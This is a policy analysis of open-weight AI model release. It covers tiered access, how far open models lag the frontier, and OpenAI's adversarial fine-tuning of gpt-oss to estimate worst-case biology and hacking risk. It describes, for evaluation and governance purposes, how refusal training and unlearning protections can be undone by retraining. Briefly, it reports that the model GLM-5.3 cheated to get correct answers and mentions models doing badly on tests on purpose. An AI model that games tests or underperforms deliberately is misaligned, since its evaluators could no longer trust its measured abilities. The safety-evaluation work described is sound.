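Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose basing access to a model on how dangerous it is. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only approved researchers download it. Medical research already works this way, with the UK Biobank and the American genetic database dbGaP giving data to researchers who meet their security standards. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

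Thinking Machines would add a tier in which customers retrain a model on the developer's servers. They would get much of the freedom of open weights, while the developer could still watch for misuse and cut off customers' access.

The approved-download tier is the weakest, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. One dishonest or careless recipient can make a restricted release public, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 100 institutions independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Sandboxes and hosted retraining avoid this problem but leave the user dependent on the host.

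Governments would also have to agree on who sets the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues consider formal international standards too slow and would have national AI safety institutes set the thresholds instead. But the institutes have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on frontier risks, while Singapore's seems to focus more on particular applications. Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage to the next, so a government could not yet copy its method into law.

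### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, a group of developers and researchers, published a framework that turns several of these ideas into a procedure. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match the frontier. It addresses misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because the group found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

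The procedure has six steps:

- Identify how people could misuse the model and how accidents could happen.
- Set thresholds. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" gives early warning of one.
- Analyse the model, including copies retrained for harm, and compare it with tools people already have. Repeat the tests after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release.
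- Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
- Reduce the risk, mostly before release, for instance by filtering the training data.
- Assign responsibilities to the developer, hosting sites and companies that adapt the model.

A developer may publish a green-zone model's weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, such as hosted access or downloads for vetted researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model until it has re-evaluated the model.

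Tse and colleagues set the thresholds by weighing what a model can do, where it will run and who might misuse it against society's ability to cope. An open-weight model therefore reaches a threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them.

This is sensible advice for a company, but two governments could apply it to the same evidence and disagree, because Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", although published weights reach every society at once. A country with well-defended hospitals and power grids could reasonably put a model in the green zone and so expose a country whose systems are years out of date.

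The framework's red lines don't change when competitors publish, but the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model beyond the frontier gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it gets a simplified evaluation.

### One model under four limits

Suppose an American company launches a hosted model that scores 58 out of 100 on a hacking test and wants to publish the weights. The best Chinese open model scores 54 and the best closed model 78, close to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the real test ExploitBench. All the scores come from copies retrained to be as dangerous as possible, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

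The fixed limit is 60, and the delay is three months from launch. Under the tiered rule, anyone may download a model that scores below 50, approved researchers may download one that scores from 50 to 70, and anything higher stays on the developer's servers. A month after the launch, a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that scores 62.

| Limit | At launch | After the Chinese release |
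|---|---|---|
| Relative ceiling | Withhold: 58 is above 54 | Publish: 58 is below 62 |
| Fixed limit of 60 | Publish | Publish |
| Three-month delay | Withhold for three months | Withhold for two more months |
| Tiered access | Approved researchers only | Approved researchers only |

The Chinese release changes the result only under the relative ceiling, although the American model's capability has not changed. Under that ceiling, the company could now also publish a successor that scored 62. The fixed limit would forbid that successor, even though anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model. If officials had set the fixed limit at 55, the company could not have published the original model either, before or after the Chinese release.

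A 4-point gap is also hard to measure. If the test has 200 independent tasks, chance gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of about 5 points. Officials would need roughly 1,200 tasks for a 4-point gap to be twice its standard error, though running both models on the same tasks could reduce that number. The result also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 70% as high as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench but only 58% as high on a similar test, ExploitGym. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, expected the first open model to reach the level of Claude Mythos to be more uneven than Mythos itself, so it could pass one test and fail another.

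Once a foreign model has crossed a fixed limit, the pressure to raise the limit will be strong. If a government raises it every time, the limit is in practice relative to foreign models, and other governments would notice. It would be better to decide in advance which dangers justify an exception. The case for an exception is fairly good for hacking, because defenders can use a comparable model to find and fix flaws, and a delay gives them some time to do it. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because defences take far longer to build.

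## How long withheld weights stay exclusive, and whom the delay affects

If American developers kept their frontier weights private, the United States could use them as a bargaining chip only until someone else released a comparable open-weight model. In late 2026, that delay was between two and seven months, depending on the ability compared and the method of counting. The delay also affects people outside any bargain, such as software maintainers and criminals, and some of them wait much longer than others.

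### Current estimates of the lag

The latest estimate of the gap in general ability comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

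The lag in hacking ability is longer. The research institute Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in October 2026. It scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The best closed models of October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

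In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also ran models through simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a real one. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

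### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. Raschka counted 93 days to December 3, but Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days. Epoch counted back from October, although Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in August. AISI counted from one release to the other. The table gives both counts, with the missing ones calculated from release dates.

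| Estimate | Open model | Lag at release | Lag on the date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | about 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | about 5 to 8 months |

The two hacking estimates agree fairly well when counted the same way. The right-hand column is more useful for an access bargain, because a government choosing between an American offer and a free model cares how old the free model's abilities are at the time. This lag grows until the next strong open release and then drops.

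The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, but four months in general ability as of May 2026. Results differ even within hacking. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed them at exploiting flaws.

Even on a single index, the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a general score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and the top matches that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error is probably shared across all the models' scores, so the lag is known more precisely than the interval suggests. But an estimate of "four months" could easily be off by a month or two.

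The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Kimi only matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it two points ahead on another index from Artificial Analysis. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all models with one fixed set gives a misleading history of the gap. Scores can also be inflated by cheating. An outside evaluation found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some of its correct answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. If that happened in other tests too, the real lag in hacking is longer than the measured one.

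It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months, so by its measure open models have been catching up. But Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### What American withholding adds to the wait

If Amazon had kept Ergo private, the best open model available to a government in December 2026 would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier. If Amazon had published Ergo but the Chinese developers had withheld their weights, the best open model would have been 177 days behind. So as long as the best open model is Chinese, American withholding lengthens the delay only if China withholds too.

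Less American openness would not by itself stop Chinese developers from learning from American models through distillation, which needs only a model's answers. A company that withholds weights still sells those answers. Even stopping distillation might not slow Chinese developers much. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain away the performance of Kimi K3.

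The position was different in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the closed frontier. It was probably the best open model of its day, and withholding it would have left the world waiting for the next best one. The United States could be in that position again if the administration gets the leading American open models it wants. Withholding their weights would then make a difference to other countries, and American companies would lose much more by keeping them private, so the promise would be a more convincing signal than it is today.

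Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued prematurely in June that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time, well below the strongest closed American models. But by the end of September, only five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that similarly capable models had arrived.

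### What three, six or twelve months are worth

How much state B would give up for a lead depends on whether Washington offers one model or a continuing supply. Suppose each month of AI progress is worth 1 unit a month to B, so a model three months ahead of the best free one is worth 3 units a month more. Suppose B also accepts limits that reduce its benefits by 4 units a month under a two-year agreement, or 96 units in total.

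If Washington hands over a single model with a lead of *L* months, free models catch up steadily and the advantage shrinks from *L* to nothing over *L* months, so B gains *L*²/2 in total. If Washington supplies each new model as it appears, the advantage stays at *L* for the two years and B gains 24*L*.

| Lead over free models | Gain from one model | Gain from every new model | Cost of the limits |
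|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 | 72 | 96 |
| 6 months | 18 | 144 | 96 |
| 12 months | 72 | 288 | 96 |

In this example, a single model is not worth the limits, even with a lead of a year. A continuing supply is worth them at six months but not at three. It breaks even at four months, but that figure depends on the invented burden of the limits, and lighter limits would lower it. A continuing supply is worth far more than a single model at any of these leads, but it also requires B to trust Washington for the longest time. If Washington held each new model back from foreigners for a month, a three-month lead would shrink to two.

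The length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, measured in human working time, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder. As a rough estimate, a three-month lead at that pace lets B's defenders give their AI tasks 1.4 times as long as the best free model can complete, a six-month lead 2.1 times, and a twelve-month lead 4.3 times.

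But Lyptus also found that the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could process five times as much text. B might therefore gain more from extra computing power than from a model six months newer, and this is a good reason to include chips or data-centre time in the offer.

Washington could lengthen a partner's lead over open-weight models by offering it unreleased models. Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. After Anthropic's November pause on general releases, the gap between its best model and its best public one may grow. A partner with access to the best model would be further ahead than the published lags suggest, though it would have to trust Washington that it was getting the best.

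### Why some countries would wait longer

A few months is the wait for a government that is willing to use Chinese weights and able to run them. Many are not.

A government that distrusts Chinese developers and refuses their models has to fall back on Ergo, which is about six months behind. American withholding lengthens the wait for such a government because it removes the best model the government would accept. In the example above, the government would therefore gain from a continuing American supply rather than lose. Safety is another reason for caution about Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it received. That result would worry a ministry planning a public chatbot more than one that wanted a tool for its own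 security staff.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, as Commey notes. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. A country without a large cluster can rent one or wait for a smaller model. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Zhang repeats an older estimate that open models trail by six months to a year, which seems to come from that finding.

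Open models can be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs about a third as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5, but is slower and wordier (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open models struggled even with those.

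All three factors make an American offer more valuable, mostly to allies that distrust China and to poorer countries. They add little to the value of an offer to China, which has the best open-weight developers and more AI chips than most countries.

### Commey's acquisition rates

Withholding weights also affects people who will never sign an agreement. The most careful attempt so far to work out whom it delays is Commey's model, in which withholding can delay defenders more than attackers.

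A group's acquisition rate, *λ*, is the sum of the rates for every route its members have to a substitute. If an intelligence agency's rate is 0.3 a year through theft, 0.25 through distillation and 0.4 through foreign releases, its total rate is 0.95 a year.

Commey assumes that the rate never changes and that groups acquire substitutes independently. The gain from release follows in a few steps. Divide *t* years into *n* short periods. The chance of finding a substitute in any one period is about *λt*/*n*, so the chance of finding none in all of them is (1 − *λt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−*λt*). Under withholding, a member of the group therefore has the ability by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−*λt*). Immediate release raises that probability to 1. If the ability is worth *q* to the group, release adds

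*q* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*λt*))] = *q*·e^(−*λt*).

At Commey's baseline rates, with *q* set to 1 for everyone, this gives the one-year gains mentioned earlier: 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunists. After two years the gains fall to 0.15 for adversaries and 0.25 for defenders, but stay nearly 1 for opportunists with no other source.

The advantage to defenders could disappear, because a model may be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's baseline sets usefulness (*q*) at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which changes the one-year gains to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were about 1.3 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, adversaries would gain more. Adversaries could also gain more if defenders found substitutes faster than they did. In one of Commey's test cases where this happens, release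 adds almost four times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

### From delay to harm

Whether these gains make release better depends on how much good or harm a unit of ability does in different hands. If a unit counted equally in each, release would add 0.50 to defence and 1.39 to attack after a year, with nearly all of the second figure coming from opportunists. If a unit did three times as much good with defenders as it did harm with attackers, defence would be slightly ahead, by 1.49 to 1.39, but nobody has measured that ratio. Commey also counts benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

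With everything included, the best policy in the baseline is to give selected defenders the AI model first and publish the weights 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards ranks a close second, permanent control third, and release with minimal restrictions last. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as advice because it is close to the analysis's two-year limit on delay.

Every number in the baseline is an assumption. To test how much these assumptions mattered, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, the delay for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

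The list of things nobody has measured includes the most important inputs:

- how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders really take to find a substitute
- how many people would attack only if a model were free and easy to use, and how much harm they would do
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how often a closed model's safeguards block legitimate defensive work

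The published lags cannot fill the first gap because they measure only the time between two releases. An attacker or a hospital also needs hardware, skill and sometimes legal permission to use the new model.

Treating the groups' lags as independent is a problem, however, because a foreign open release reaches everyone on the same day. Suppose Commey's rates cover every other route, and a comparable Chinese model that all groups can run appears after exactly six months. Withholding then delays adversaries by 4.8 months on average, defenders by 5.1 and opportunists by the full six. The difference between adversaries and defenders shrinks from four and a half months in the baseline to about nine days. This largely removes Commey's worry that withholding favours attackers, but it also removes most of what withholding could achieve against them.

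A state that already has a comparable model loses nothing when the United States withholds one. In that case, withholding mainly hinders weaker attackers, and it may deprive defenders in the United States of a tool.

### Using the delay to defend

A short lead is worth more if defenders use it. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender gets protection running before an adversary finds a substitute or the weights come out. At the baseline rates, defenders need about five months on average to get protection running. With a two-week head start, like the one Z.ai gave its partners before publishing GLM-5.3, the chance of success is 9%. It rises to 55% with five months and 70% with a year, but never exceeds 72%, because some adversaries will always find a substitute first.

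The nearest real case is Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that the trusted defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before similar models reached everyone else. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. In a controlled test, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Partner governments that received American models a few months early would have the same problem with their own software, so an access offer aimed at defence would need to include help with repairs.

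## The gpt-oss release and adversarial fine-tuning tests as a shared standard

Any capability limit on open release needs a way to measure what a model could do after someone has retrained it for harm. OpenAI made one of the most detailed public attempts to measure this in August 2025, before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. Governments that wanted a common limit could start from this adversarial fine-tuning test, but they would have to agree on several questions that OpenAI decided for itself.

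### The release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, about two weeks after the White House published its Action Plan. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, released in 2019. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and alter them and sell products built on them. The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

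The larger gpt-oss model was about as good at reasoning as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, and generally weaker than o3, a larger one. OpenAI published a good model but kept its best ones private. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while protecting its most valuable technology.

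OpenAI gave other reasons in its announcement. It said open models would help poorer countries and small organisations that could not afford closed ones, and that American open models would "help expand democratic AI rails". That sounds much like the Action Plan's call for open models founded on American values, but the plan can't have prompted the project, because training the larger model alone took 2.1 million hours of chip time.

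The release did serve the plan's aims. CAISI's download figures imply that gpt-oss's first-month downloads were roughly double DeepSeek R1's, or more. An American company could evidently attract users to an open model without publishing its best one.

### What OpenAI retrained and measured

Developers had mostly judged the safety of open models by how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, made changes themselves as such an attacker would.

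Wallace and colleagues imagined a group with skilled staff, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They retrained the model until it almost never refused, then made two specialised versions. They trained the biology version to use a web browser better and gave it expert material, with extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind human experts. They trained the hacking version on 264 competition puzzles. They did not make a version for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up its own development, because the model was not close to a dangerous level there.

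The main results, with the levels that human experts reached on the same tests, were as follows.

| Test | What it measures | Expert level | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Knowledge and planning across five stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Obscure, hands-on laboratory knowledge, in multiple-choice form | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below, but close to o3 |
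| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54%, or 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | Below |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Breaking into a small system, with 12 attempts | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Simulated networks | A complete attack in many steps | Not measured | 0% without help |

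SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated R1, with a browser.

Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing, but almost none in hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped with only 4% of them. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws in private, but would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

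OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help making known biological threats. The finding contributed to the decision to publish.

### An absolute and a relative comparison

The test shows whether the retrained model crosses a fixed danger threshold and how much risk it adds beyond models that people can already download. That added risk is the marginal risk that NTIA wanted to measure.

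Wallace and colleagues answered the first question largely by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. ChatGPT Agent, launched in July, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, so the threshold for High lay somewhere between these two closed models. The comparison is reasonable evidence because gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly everything, but it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

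For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the best of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. They did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which is the safer error when deciding whether to publish the weights.

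The answer also changed during the tests. The main open model for comparison was at first R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then Chinese developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these were good enough in biology that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open models could do. Özcan and colleagues objected to this kind of shifting baseline.

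OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, not with that of open models. Later tests by CAISI suggest that a comparison with open models might have given a different answer for hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, gpt-oss scored 49.5%, against 35.5% for R1-0528. gpt-oss was still well below OpenAI's danger line, but a rule based only on the best existing open model might have stopped its release.

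More often, a relative rule is too permissive, because it can miss risk that builds up across releases. Suppose a test has a danger line at 60%, the best open model scores 40%, and companies may publish any model that scores up to 3 points higher. An American company publishes a model that scores 43%, a Chinese company follows with 46%, and they continue to take turns. With a release every two months, the seventh model would score 61% and cross the line after 14 months. A rule that also applied the absolute comparison would allow the first six releases and stop the seventh.

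Something like this happened with models' hacking ability in 2025. In CAISI's tests on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web software, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 26.7%, R1-0528 36.0%, gpt-oss 42.2% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 50.5%. Each release raised the score by less than 10 points, but together they nearly doubled it in about ten months.

Requiring the increase to be statistically measurable would not solve the problem. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so with scores around 45%, a company whose model led by 10 points could still honestly report no clear difference.

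Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases could not gradually push open models to a High level. They also expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether they should change the release threshold because of the accumulated gains.

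### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench and reported more clearly which failures were refusals. It rejected one reviewer's proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its danger thresholds. The reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.

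METR (2025) published its own account in October, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. Reviewers could suggest only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, on the criteria for High capability.

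That sixth recommendation is the most important for a shared standard. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. It described the final judgment as "holistic". ProtocolQA probably mattered a great deal, because o3 had already beaten the expert level on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using. Without knowing the thresholds, an outsider could repeat much of OpenAI's experiment but could not work out what score would have stopped the release. METR suggested publishing thresholds and keeping them fixed between models, or at least sharing them with reviewers before the tests begin.

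METR also pointed out a case that OpenAI had not asked it to consider. A biology company with more money than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone with few resources could then misuse the improved model without paying for the retraining.

### Filtering and tamper resistance

Removing dangerous material from the training data remains the most promising defence against hostile retraining. The studies that Tse and colleagues review found that removing this material did not harm the models' unrelated abilities.

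OpenAI's results are less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved that other data, and found no substantial difference in biology. Halving data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this does not contradict the other studies. But it means a government should not accept a developer's statement that it filtered its data as proof that the model lacks an ability.

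Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds with a browser or that an attacker gives it in documents. Researchers still don't know exactly which training material produces which abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training gpt-oss on the material that was filtered out, which they did not try.

Other methods protect a finished model. Some make its refusals harder to undo, and others try to remove dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that attackers can often defeat both kinds with little further training, and that the removal methods tend to hide knowledge without deleting it. Tests of these protections can also overstate how durable they are. A newer idea is to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model, which the developer would leave out of the release. Researchers have shown this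 only in small models.

Moonshot gave the clearest commercial example of deliberately reducing a model's capabilities in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

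The reduction is real but modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the published version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cut therefore moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it, in effect limiting Moonshot's model relative to a rival's.

The two scores also don't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from Moonshot's description that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably reduced the ability during that later training, and the base still contains whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. An attacker would need suitable training material and a great deal of computing power to restore the ability. An adversarial fine-tuning test could measure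 how much computing power that would take.

The cut is still useful evidence for an American negotiator. A Chinese company gave up some performance on a commercially valuable skill and published how much it lost. American officials could ask American developers to do what a competitor has already done.

### Who has adopted or recommended the test

Thinking Machines ran a similar adversarial fine-tuning test on its Inkling models. It and OpenAI each designed their own tests and made their own decisions, so the two examples do not yet amount to an American standard. The August 2026 review framework, which exempts open-weight models, does not create one either.

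The strongest recommendation for adversarial fine-tuning tests comes from Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They call worst-case testing of this kind a necessary step before an open-weight release and cite OpenAI's study as an example of how to do it. They would also give auditors full access to the weights, because an auditor who can only send questions to a model can't test what retraining would do. The framework is voluntary and does not bind other Chinese companies.

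The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of open models that pose a systemic risk. Adversarial testing usually means trying to trick a model with clever prompts, which is a weaker test than retraining it. A state could meet such a requirement without learning what a determined user could do with the weights.

### What a test between governments would need

Governments would first have to agree on the attacker. Zhang, in a project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that companies often leave this assumption vague. Zhang proposes describing an attacker in advance by six attributes:

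- technical skill
- existing knowledge of the field
- organisation
- infrastructure
- money
- time

Researchers who run medical trials similarly publish their plans before they see any results, which makes it harder to choose convenient assumptions afterwards.

OpenAI's description of its adversarial fine-tuning tests was fairly detailed, but it would be too loose for a treaty. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 400,000 hours, about a fifth of what gpt-oss-120b took to train, while $9 million buys 3.6 million hours, more than the whole training run. Two governments could both follow a rule requiring a seven-figure budget and reach opposite results because one spent nine times as much.

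Kimi K3 shows how much the budget can matter. If Maier is right about the shared base, Moonshot raised the model's hacking score from 33.3% to 90.5% within about three months by training it further. Moonshot had the original developer's knowledge and presumably spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could. A test with a small budget would have missed most of that potential in July. Such a test might still fairly estimate what a criminal group could do, but a foreign military could afford an effort like Moonshot's. Governments would therefore need to test with at least two budgets. They would probably agree more easily on the smaller one, since limits on published weights are unlikely to hold back a major power for long.

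The tester's skill matters as much as the budget. OpenAI used its best training methods, but a company that wants to release a model's weights has a reason to try less hard, and a weak attempt makes any model look safe. One remedy would be to require each testing body to retrain gpt-oss, whose weights are public, and reach an agreed score before it could certify a new model.

The tasks have to be the same too. OpenAI's two documents on gpt-oss already differ slightly on tacit knowledge, where the study puts the retrained model a point ahead of o3 and the model card puts o3 first. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with the model card's. A difference like this could become a dispute about cheating between governments. A standard would have to specify the exact model version, the tools, the number of attempts and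 how to count refusals.

Two governments have already used common hacking tasks to evaluate a model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and Washington and Beijing would find it harder to agree on tasks that revealed how each attacks computer networks.

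Biology raises the same difficulty, because a good test of weapons knowledge can show people what matters in making a weapon. OpenAI used harmless stand-ins for most of its biology tests. Its laboratory questions concern ordinary experiments, and it kept the most sensitive set private. Governments could share such stand-ins openly and let each national tester keep a secret set, reporting only whether a model had passed. Keeping questions secret also prevents developers from training a model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose.

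The retrained model is also hazardous, and OpenAI did not release its retrained versions of gpt-oss. If an American company gave an unreleased model to a Chinese tester and the model failed, the tester would have a dangerous version of a model that the limit was meant to keep private. The tests would have to take place on the developer's own machines or at a neutral site, with inspectors watching and no copies leaving.

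That arrangement would also make the testing more independent. METR's review shows what a company can withhold from an outsider who depends on its permission. CAISI could test for the United States, but Beijing would have little reason to accept its verdict alone, and Washington would have little reason to accept a Chinese institute's. If inspectors from both sides watched the same test, the two governments would only have to trust the procedure. Each would still have to accept that the other's inspectors might learn something about its own companies' methods.

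Finally, a passing result would become outdated, because researchers keep finding better ways to retrain models and better software for running them as agents. Such software might fix many of gpt-oss's hacking failures, including poor use of time and tools. Tse and colleagues would require new tests when the model or its tools change, but a published model also needs retesting when outsiders learn to do more with it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

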